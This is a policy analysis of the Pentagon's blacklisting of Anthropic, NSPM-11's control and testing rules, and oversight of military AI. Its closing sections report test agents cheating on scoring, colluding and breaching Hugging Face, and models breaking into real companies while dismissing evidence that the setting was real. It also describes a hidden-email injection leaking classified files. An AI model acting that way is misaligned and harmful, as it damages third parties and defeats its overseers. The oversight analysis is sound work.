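### Why the courts disagreed

Lin concluded that the government had narrowed its case during the lawsuit. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The government stopped defending that claim after Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was distrust of Anthropic, which Michael attributed partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin held that punishing the company for its public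 criticism violated the First Amendment, and that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not open disagreement over a contract.

The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, read the 2018 Act more broadly. *Bot Mutiny* quotes their holding that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic could not access installed models, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using systems that were never updated. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

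Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should require deception because it appears in the Act beside words such as "sabotage," and that it therefore does not cover a supplier that openly enforces the terms of its contract.

The two readings of the statutes can both be right, and the majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of section 3252. The findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin was also reviewing Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott order, whose language was openly hostile, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under the 2018 Act, which explains some of the difference. But the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, whereas the government told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter its models regardless of the Pentagon's contractual rights,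 a risk that accepting the term would not have removed.

Henderson's reading also seems better suited to AI. Every developer shapes its models through training and so "manipulates" them in the majority's sense, which means the definition does little to distinguish dangerous suppliers from safe ones. The majority's strongest point is that tests cannot reveal everything a model will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. But the limits of testing are a reason for caution with any supplier's model, and the government gave Lin no evidence that its own testing would miss a change Anthropic had made.

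The government's conduct also undercuts its claim about the danger. Lin's order cites news reports from around April that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model.

### Where the case stands

The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force, so the Pentagon and its contractors may not build Claude into the department's systems. Lin's ruling removed the section 3252 designation, the ban across other agencies and the order that barred military contractors from all business with Anthropic. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business.

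On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are too few to support a confident prediction, but they show that the panel's decision may not be final.

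### What other companies accepted

The deadline in Hegseth's January instruction on "any lawful use" language passed on July 8. If the department followed the instruction, the eight companies that signed agreements in May accepted that language. Hegseth told Amodei in February that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

OpenAI's terms may have been more complicated. On February 27, the day the government broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal that reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called the layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, which Lin's order describes, but he was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business, so his remark is weak evidence that the layer does nothing. If the layer blocks some requests, OpenAI has more practical control over the Pentagon's use than Anthropic ever had, and Hegseth's objection to a supplier's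 veto is harder to understand. If it only records requests, OpenAI gave up the power to refuse them.

### How NSPM-11 responds

Two provisions of NSPM-11 respond to the dispute. One requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company has "the capability" to block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval.

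The wording is unclear about whether government approval can excuse all of these acts or only modification. Nguyen interprets the approval as covering disabling and degrading too. If it covers only modification, a company could not keep an emergency off switch even if the agency wanted it to have one.

The clause would not have prevented the dispute with Anthropic. On the evidence before Lin, Claude Gov already satisfied the clause, because Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down an installed model. A ban in a usage policy is a promise by the customer and does not enable the supplier to block the banned use.

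The other provision penalizes companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. Agencies must end contracts with them as far as the law permits, either for default, which treats the supplier as having broken the contract, or for the government's convenience, which requires no fault. The rule also covers work that a company does as a subcontractor. The Pentagon got Claude largely through other firms, so cancelling only Anthropic's own contracts would have left those arrangements in place.

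NSPM-11 does not define a "pattern", give companies a hearing or mention "all lawful uses". The Council on Foreign Relations says, in its introduction to the assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz, that agencies must drop companies that repeatedly limit government use. That is probably the intention, but under the text an official would have to argue that a usage limit conflicts with one of the four pillars, perhaps as an "unnecessary barrier" to adoption. The same rule could apply to a company that built tools for unlawful surveillance, which the pillars also forbid. In a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the pillars to become contract requirements, which could make the standard clearer.

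An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year, for example to keep a model that an operation depends on or to test a company's system. They must report the waiver in writing to the president's science and national security advisers within 30 days, but nobody has to tell Congress or the public.

Using this clause is milder than a supply-chain designation, because it ends a company's government work without labelling the company a threat or frightening its other customers. It is also easier to defend in court. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but objected to the penalties it added. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, similarly contrasts the rarely used statute the Pentagon relied on with the ordinary procurement channels it could have used. An agency still could not freely use the clause to punish criticism, because the Supreme Court held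 in 1996 that the First Amendment protects government contractors from retaliation for their speech.

### An example: an update that refuses a task

A military cyber unit lawfully uses a model to write code that could disable an enemy's power stations. The vendor learns that criminals are using its public model to attack hospitals' electricity supplies, so it trains a new version that refuses to write any code for attacking power equipment.

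If the Pentagon runs the model on its own network, as it did with Claude Gov, the unit notices nothing at first, because an installed model does not change and the vendor can only offer a replacement. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before they approve it for operations. If the tests include a power station task, the testers will see the refusal and can keep the old version or ask for a different one. The clause does not forbid the vendor from training or offering the update.

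The result changes if the unit connects to a model on the vendor's own servers, where the vendor could replace it overnight. The clause forbids that arrangement if the change is "material" and the unit depends on the model. NSPM-11 defines neither condition. If the unit sends 1,000 requests a day and refusals rise from two to ten a day, the model has barely changed on average. But if the eight additional requests it refuses are the unit's main task, the model has become useless to the unit. It would be better for a contract to list the tasks that must keep working than to set a percentage.

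NSPM-11 requires approval from the "Federal Government" but doesn't specify which official must give it. If the NSA and the Army share a model and disagree about whether to update it, the memorandum does not settle whose decision counts.

Approval becomes more urgent when the model has a dangerous flaw. Suppose the vendor discovers that a sentence hidden in an email can make the model copy classified files into its replies. The vendor could protect its commercial customers within hours, but it must warn the agency and wait for permission because the clause has no exception for emergencies. The agency can stop the leak at once by switching the model off, but the unit then loses its tool. If nobody at the agency answers and the vendor cuts off access itself to prevent a leak, it breaches the policy. A single breach should not lead to termination under NSPM-11, which requires repeated conduct,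 but the contract could impose its own penalty.

Agencies could solve most of this in advance by writing contracts that name an officer available at all hours, pre-approve certain emergency fixes, and require both sides to keep an earlier safe version ready. The vendor would then act with the government's knowledge and approval, as the clause requires.

The vendor's update makes the model refuse a function the Pentagon wants, and under the majority's reading in the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a good motive is no defence. A secretary who disliked the update could therefore try to exclude the vendor as a supply-chain risk, even though the vendor had disclosed the change.

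### Company, executive, courts or Congress

Nguyen divides the dispute into who controls a deployed system and what the system may lawfully do. NSPM-11 settles the question of control in the government's favour, but it does not settle whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress has the authority to decide what the system may lawfully do.

The best argument for letting the company decide is that it knows the model. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of how Claude behaves and fails, not from second-guessing military expertise. This argument is persuasive on autonomous weapons, where the ban depended on a claim about reliability that tests could confirm or refute. It is less persuasive on surveillance, because knowing how a model fails gives a company no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have. The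 company's executives are also unelected, and when Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could take the same work to a competitor.

One reason to let the executive decide is that the president is elected, has access to the intelligence and answers for the outcome of a war. With a single rule from the executive, an officer who uses eight companies' models also doesn't have to remember eight sets of restrictions. But under "all lawful uses", agencies in effect set their own limits. The executive's conduct in this dispute is also a reason for doubt, because Hegseth designated a major American company based on a short memo whose central technical claim the government later abandoned.

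Courts are independent of both sides and can make the government show its evidence. Without the lawsuit, the public would probably not know how little analysis lay behind the designation. But courts act late and only on the case in front of them. Both courts ruled on how the Pentagon treated a supplier, not on whether it may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Judges also hesitate to interfere in wartime. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk" of one company's financial losses against having judges manage military technology during a conflict.

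Congress can set a limit that applies to every agency and supplier, and voters can hold its members responsible. Nguyen argues that the authority to decide belongs to Congress. The objection is that Congress has been slow to use it, as the bills on weapons and surveillance show, and may write a vague rule or approve uses that Anthropic refused. Nguyen's proposal would also have Congress adopt the Pentagon's revised rules on autonomous weapons "once issued", but lawmakers should read those rules before they agree to make them permanent.

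Congress has the best claim to decide which uses are forbidden, because a company can set limits only for its own product, a president only for one administration and a court only for one case. A company should be able to refuse work that it thinks its model cannot do safely, and to lose the contract as a result. Amodei offered roughly this when he proposed to help the Pentagon change suppliers. The government's power to exclude a company as a security threat undermines this arrangement, because a company that refuses could lose far more than the contract. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members feared the same treatment.

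### What would settle the question

A decision by the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court would settle what a company risks by refusing the government's terms, but not which uses are allowed. If the judges adopted Henderson's reading, a company could openly insist on limits and risk only its government business. If they sided with the majority, the executive would in practice set the terms, since few suppliers would risk a designation to keep those limits in a contract.

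Congress would have to name the forbidden uses in a statute to rule them out for every supplier's model. It could separately amend the 2018 Act so that a limit a company openly negotiates does not count as a supply-chain risk. Without that amendment, the Pentagon could still punish a company for setting stricter limits than the statute's.

The Pentagon's contracts with its current suppliers would show who sets the limits now. If every supplier accepted "any lawful use" without exceptions, the executive sets them for as long as those contracts last. If even one kept a ban like Anthropic's, the "any lawful use" term was less essential than the D.C. Circuit believed, and Anthropic's claim of retaliation would be much stronger. Congress could find out by requiring the Pentagon to disclose the usage terms and any waivers it grants under NSPM-11.

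## Whether agencies can check their own AI systems

NSPM-11 makes the agencies that use military AI responsible for checking whether the systems work and whether their users keep to the limits set on them. Agency staff design the tests, and commanders and directors are accountable for the results. Under Biden, companies could volunteer their frontier models for testing by a civilian standards body. Nguyen describes the new approach as bringing testing in-house. Critics want people who do not report to the user to do at least some of the checking.

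The people who test the Pentagon's AI systems can work for the Pentagon. Its operational test office has examined weapons for four decades without answering to the officials who buy them. Whether testers can report bad results without losing their jobs or budgets matters more than whether they work for the department.

### How testing is meant to work

The Pentagon normally tests a weapon in several ways. Developmental tests show whether it meets its technical specifications, and live fire tests show what happens when real munitions hit it or when it hits a target. In operational tests, troops use the weapon to see whether it would be useful in combat. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, describes operational tests as especially important.

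NSPM-11 adds standard test methods, a test range and continued monitoring for AI. An agency could use all three to check a model that finds missile launchers in satellite images. It would first set a requirement, perhaps that the model find 95 percent of launchers. It would then test the model on images the developer had never seen, and afterward on the range, where analysts would use it against decoys and camouflage. Once the model was in service, the agency would compare a sample of the model's answers each week with what analysts later confirmed, and withdraw the model if the error rate rose.

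The memorandum does not spell out steps like these. It calls for methods that cover "conformity verification and sustainment", which presumably means checking that the installed system matches the one that passed and that it keeps working. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes a GAO review that found the Pentagon's general testing policies were also not fully consistent with good practice, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly during development and using digital twins, which are detailed computer replicas of a system. GAO made 13 recommendations.

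### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

Testing the launcher model is laborious but manageable, because it does one thing and each answer is right or wrong. If its true error rate were one in 1,000, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of processing 3,000 images without a mistake. An error-free run of that length is therefore fairly good evidence that the true rate is lower, provided the test images resemble those the model will process in war.

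A headquarters might use the same language model to summarise intercepted calls and to rank targets. Passing a test on the first task is little evidence of how well the model does the second. If the headquarters used the model for 20 tasks and wanted the same level of confidence in each, it would need 60,000 trials. A person would have to judge many of the answers because they would have no simple key. Judging all 60,000 at ten minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one expert. Another model could do some of the grading, but somebody would have to test that model too.

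Test results also go out of date, because developers release new versions several times a year, and a new version can be better on average but worse at the one task a unit cares about. Agencies can reduce the testing by testing heavily only where a mistake could kill someone or put them under surveillance, and by rerunning a smaller set of tests after each update. They would then depend on monitoring to find problems the tests miss.

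### The methods due in October

The standard test methods were due on October 3 and had not been published as of December 9. The responsible officials may still have met the deadline, because they only had to send the methods to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who review them before publication "where appropriate". Some of the methods may also be classified.

In October, the NSA (2026) and other agencies published advice on how organisations should prepare for and manage AI incidents. The advice is useful after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't provide a way to test a model before use. It came from the NSA's "Super Intelligence Security Center", apparently the AI Security Center under a new name. Croxton (2026) explains in *'Super Intelligence'* that Trump is trying to rebrand AI with that term.

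Training is behind too. NSPM-11 called for a curriculum to be in use by October 3. *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* (Graham, 2026) reported on December 7 that the Pentagon was still creating some "very basic" required training. That training may be separate from the NSPM-11 curriculum, but staff without even basic training are poorly equipped to notice when a model fails.

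### The Pentagon's operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983. According to CBS News, lawmakers worried that the Pentagon lacked a clear, independent view of how its weapons performed in real conditions. The office oversees the services' tests and reports on them to Congress.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's test office to cut staff and stop any work the law did not require. He expected this to save $300 million a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* reports that he thought the office slowed delivery of the best systems to troops, while former senior defence officials warned that the Pentagon would lose its independent check.

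GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorised civilian posts before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled, but also reports a low of 30. The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some had been cancelled or merged. But the remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract.

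These views come from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that the checks had missed. But it concluded that the cuts limit how deeply and widely the office can check. Senator Warren and other lawmakers cited the audit in an August letter to Hegseth and complained that the Pentagon had provided no analysis to justify the cuts (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Congress had also ordered the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation affected testing. That report had not arrived by May 2026, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

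Even at full strength, the office might not see much of the Pentagon's AI. Its formal mandate centres on major weapon programmes and leaves out the "middle tier", a faster route for buying new systems. Staff told GAO that the military services could use this route to avoid some tests. A language model that the Pentagon buys as a service fits the mandate even less well.

### The office that both promotes and polices AI

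The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer is the Pentagon official closest to these models. GAO's October audit, *Artificial Intelligence*, says the officer leads the development and deployment of AI across the department and also oversees whether it is used responsibly. An official whose success depends on rapid deployment therefore has to decide when to slow it down. The January 2026 strategy that the officer must carry out favors speed, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

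The staffing figures suggest that responsible use of AI has not been the Pentagon's priority. The team responsible for it had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each member of the team. The services do most of the testing, but three people could hardly review even the paperwork carefully.

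GAO recommended that the officer fix the staffing and set out who does what in the council that is supposed to resolve problems. It also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI, which suggests that asking the Pentagon directly had not been enough.

### Checks from outside the chain of command

Inspectors general investigate their own agencies but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen others. Many audits of targeting software would involve both war plans and intelligence, and the law lets the defense secretary stop an audit that involves either if national security requires it, though Congress must be told.

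The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy, so even a full board would have little role in overseeing weapons. It has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left one member.

GAO belongs to Congress, so the president and the Pentagon cannot dismiss its auditors. In 2026 it produced the best public evidence on whether agencies can check their own AI systems, but it cannot compel an agency to act. It also does not test models itself, and its October audit covered staffing, guidance and meetings, not error rates.

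Congressional committees have the most power because they control the money. They can also put pressure on officials. According to War on the Rocks, the Senate's fiscal 2027 defence bill would restrict officials' travel until they met certain objectives. But committees depend on what agencies tell them, and the public learns even less. GAO notes that the Pentagon is exempt from the inventory of AI uses that civilian agencies must submit.

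| Body | Independent of the user? | Capacity or recent change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test office | Yes, but the defense secretary controls its staffing | 89 civilian posts cut to 30, then raised to 45 | Built around major weapon programmes |
| Chief Digital and AI Officer's responsible-use team | No | 3 of 10 positions filled in February 2026 | Same official leads deployment |
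| Pentagon inspector general | Largely | President dismissed the incumbent in January 2025 | Secretary can block sensitive audits |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Partly; the president removed members | One member left after January 2025 | Covers counterterrorism and privacy |
| GAO | Yes | Two relevant Pentagon audits from June to October 2026 | Can only recommend |
| Congressional committees | Yes | Receive briefings, reports and waiver notices | Rely on agencies for information |

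### What Congress required for fiscal 2026

Congress tried to fill part of this gap in the NDAA for fiscal 2026. Section 1533, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), requires the Pentagon to set up a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles, and the Pentagon must use it to assess every "major" AI system.

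*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (AGORA, 2025) creates a committee led by the deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must prepare policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence, and examine how people could override them.

| Requirement | Due | Who learns of it |
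|---|---|---|
| Steering committee set up | April 1, 2026 | No notice required |
| Task force on "sandboxes", isolated places to try out AI | April 1, 2026 | Committees, by August 1 |
| Model assessment team set up | June 1, 2026 | Committees, within 30 days |
| Update on security rules for AI contractors | June 16, 2026 | Committees |
| Lead offices named for each field of AI use | January 1, 2027 | Committees, within 30 days |
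| Steering committee's report | January 31, 2027 | Committees; unclassified part public |
| Assessment framework finished | June 1, 2027 | Committees, within 30 days |
| Major AI systems assessed | January 1, 2028 | Committees, within 30 days |

*The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), reports no public sign by June 30 that the steering committee existed. The Pentagon did not have to announce the committee, so it may exist anyway. In March, Senator Banks wrote to Hegseth stressing the committee's importance for competition with China (Office of Senator Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026) and asking for a staff briefing within 60 days. The committee has no staff or budget of its own, and it could satisfy the law by meeting three or four times before its report.

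The assessment team has a stronger mandate but a slow timetable. A model that the Pentagon adopted in June 2026 might be several versions out of date before anyone had to assess it. Congress also put the team under the Chief Digital and AI Officer, who already had the conflict of interest.

Basumallik and colleagues identify another gap in the definition of a major system, which must have at least 500 users a year. The threshold makes sense for office software, but it would exempt a tool that helped 60 planners choose targets from the required assessment, while a chatbot that helped 600 clerks with personnel records could be covered. Congress could fix this by considering the harm a mistake would cause as well as the number of users.

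Congress gave the intelligence agencies a more demanding instruction. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes section 6603, which calls for testing standards that cover performance, safety, fairness, transparency and lawfulness. The last three are not among NSPM-11's four technical qualities. Section 1507 bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain teams that attack its own systems to find weaknesses, unless the secretary first certifies specified facts to Congress.

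Earlier defence laws help Congress oversee autonomous weapons. The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, so the committees should find out even if officials revise it in secret. The Pentagon must also report each year through 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved or deployed.

### What the fiscal 2027 text adds

The negotiated text that the Senate Armed Services Committee released on December 8 seems to respond to the damage at the test office. The House copy has one section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports, and another on a repository for test data and regional test hubs. GAO had asked in June whether the deputies needed more senior rank and whether the Pentagon should stop relying on a contractor's data store. A third section would "improve" an alternative testing pathway for some programmes,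 but it is unclear from the title whether that means better tests or fewer of them.

Section 234, which is specifically about AI, sets up a pilot of "automated data security posture management", software that continually looks for sensitive data stored in the wrong place or accessible to the wrong people. This matters because a model connected to an agency's files can find in seconds a document that someone left unprotected years ago. The pilot could stop a model from revealing secrets, but it would not show whether the model's answers are right.

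Incident reporting would do more to reveal errors. The House committee's bill included a programme to track and fix AI failures across the department and a framework for deploying models faster, according to MeriTalk. The Senate draft would have required the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its safety testing with Congress, NOTUS reported. Both committees wanted some kind of reporting, which gave negotiators an easy basis for agreement, but it is unconfirmed whether they kept it. Rocco's *NDAA AI Provisions Fall Short of Building an AI-Forward War Department* relays ARI's complaint in May that the first House draft had no clear standards for testing advanced AI.

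### What the operations in Venezuela and Iran show

The United States used AI in both of its large operations in 2026, but little about that use is public. Press reports on Venezuela establish little more than that Claude played some part in the January raid. Nobody outside the government can say what it did, how often it was wrong or whether anyone had tested it for that task. The raid's success is weak evidence of how well the model performed, because the raid might have succeeded even if the model's contribution was useless.

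The strike on the girls' school in Iran reportedly followed from outdated data about the site. The targeting software could have passed a test of whether it recognised buildings correctly, since the building was there. The fault lay in an old record and in a process that let people act on it. To catch such a fault before a strike, testers would have to examine the database, the software and the reviewing officers together, and keep doing so during the war.

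This is one case, and a targeting staff without AI could have made the same mistake from the same outdated record. It is still a reason not to rely on tests of the model alone. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That principle is legally sound, but it does not help an operator notice that a record is outdated.

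### Experiments on models and on the people who use them

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how models behave in a crisis by having three commercial models play the leaders of nuclear powers against each other in 21 simulated games. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 percent of the games. OpenAI's model was fairly restrained in open-ended games and much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

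The 95 percent figure predicts very little about a real crisis, because no military has proposed giving a model that authority, the crises were invented, and newer models have replaced the ones in the study. The effect of the deadline is more useful to testers. An agency that tested the model only in scenarios with no deadline would have approved it without seeing that its behaviour changed under time pressure, when commanders would most want its advice.

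Automation bias is a user's over-reliance on machine advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment on it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants tried to identify aircraft, then saw advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI and could change their answers. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it a little. Those who knew slightly more were the most inclined to defer to it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

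The participants were members of the public making harmless choices on a screen. Trained officers might do better, or they might do worse because officers in a war are tired and hurried. If the pattern holds in the military, very basic training could do harm as well as good, because it might move people from mild distrust to too much trust. The experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge and did not measure the effect of a course, so this is a possibility for the Pentagon to test before it trains everyone.

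### The case for internal checks

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for an agency to test its own AI systems, but testers with security clearances could protect it without working for the agency that uses the system. A realistic test of a targeting model needs real intelligence, and an enemy could use the results to fool the system. The operational test office and GAO's auditors already handle classified programmes.

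Expertise is a better reason for agencies to test their own systems. An outside engineer may find a model's answer about the location of an artillery battery fluent and well supported, while an artillery officer sees that no battery would be placed there. Agencies need expertise in both the mission and the model, but they have too few people who understand the model. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), officials at several federal agencies described difficulty getting technical experts even to evaluate contractors' proposals. Splitting this small supply of experts between internal and external testers could leave both too weak. Technical expertise doesn't guarantee safe testing, however, since the AI companies have far more of it than the agencies and still lost control of models during their own tests in the summer of 2026.

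Supporters also argue that responsibility should be clear, and a commander who can point to an outside board's approval has an excuse when something goes wrong. Horowitz writes that the memorandum's language on accountable commanders would be a meaningful step if the administration followed it, which he doubts. The House committee's bill required procedures to identify who authorised, supervised and could stop each use of force involving AI. Still, the operational test office has judged weapons since the 1980s, and commanders who rely on its tests remain responsible for firing them.

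Agencies can and should do most of the testing themselves, but the evidence does not support leaving all of it to them, at least with their present staff. The people in charge of responsible use are too few, their boss is also in charge of rapid deployment, and the Pentagon has cut the one internal office with a long record of independence. Nguyen, who generally supports the in-house approach, also wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. EPIC's complaint that NSPM-11 supports rights in words only is harder to answer while nobody outside the agencies can see test results.

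### Results that agencies could publish

The Pentagon could publish most of the information that would settle the dispute without helping an enemy. It could release its test methods without the test questions. It could also report each year how many AI systems it had tested, how many it had delayed or withdrawn as a result, and how many incidents it had recorded. If it tested hundreds of systems and none failed, the tests would probably be too easy.

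A direct comparison would be more convincing. The Pentagon could let a security-cleared team from outside the chain of command retest 50 systems that internal testers had approved. The case for new oversight bodies would be weak if the team found serious faults in one or two systems, but the present arrangement would be very hard to defend if it found them in 15.

Agencies could also measure over-reliance in an exercise by slipping 20 false targets into a list of 400 and counting how many the reviewing officers caught, first with ten seconds per target and then with two minutes. If officers caught 19 both times, human review would be an effective safeguard even at ten seconds per target. If they caught four in ten seconds and 17 in two minutes, Congress would have evidence for setting a minimum review time.

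## Whether voluntary cooperation with AI companies is enough

An agency can inspect the AI systems it uses, but it has no right to inspect a model that a company is still developing, because Executive Order 14409 lets the company decide whether to grant access. Soon after the order, between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that models they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission.

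### The framework's record

The order gave officials until August 1 to finish the framework for early access. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House said it had met the deadline but would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. On August 4 officials discussed the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies were in the room.

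It is unclear which companies joined the voluntary arrangement. Fortune reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to it, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements. Both accounts could be right, since a company can agree in private.

In mid-October, Conner still listed as open questions which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. As of December 9, there was no public report that a company had submitted a model under the framework or that the NSA's director had designated one. The government may be using the framework in secret, but outsiders have no basis for crediting it with any result.

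An older testing programme has produced more results. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 model assessments by May and had voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. SecureWorld says this covers every major American frontier developer, but its list leaves out Meta. The number of assessments shows that companies will let the government test their models, but not whether a test ever changed a company's plans.

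The government did change one release in June, before the framework existed. The risk intelligence firm RANE (2026) reports that OpenAI gave in to pressure from the administration and at first offered its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the "long-term default". Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory licence with no basis in statute. Informal pressure avoids that problem as long as the company complies and does not sue.

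The June restriction applied to OpenAI's customers but not to its own experiments. Less than two weeks after confirming the restriction, OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a model in the restricted series, in the test that led to the summer's worst incident.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI began the test on July 8 to measure how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did.

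Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents that received them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. Some joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials and some internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI conceded in its report that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner.

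Hugging Face found the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, blamed an autonomous AI system, but the company did not know whose it was. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI did not know either. Willison recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI began investigating a compromise of its own systems. On July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found in that investigation, learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and realised the two incidents were the same. It announced this the next day.

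### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a contractor's test environment had left them connected.

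One model broke into a real company and reached a database of customer or business records. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three affected organisations by the time it published its findings on July 30, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, while collecting records for METR. It dated from January, and the first search had missed it. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

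Anthropic also changed its explanation in September, after a fast first disclosure that was too favourable to the models. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had tended to dismiss evidence that they were not in one, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The most troubling case was Claude Mythos 5, which usually kept attacking in reruns even when researchers made it clearer that the setting was real.

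Meta and Google made similar admissions. CNN reported in August that a Meta AI model had hacked another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies, which it called the first known breakout by Google's AI.

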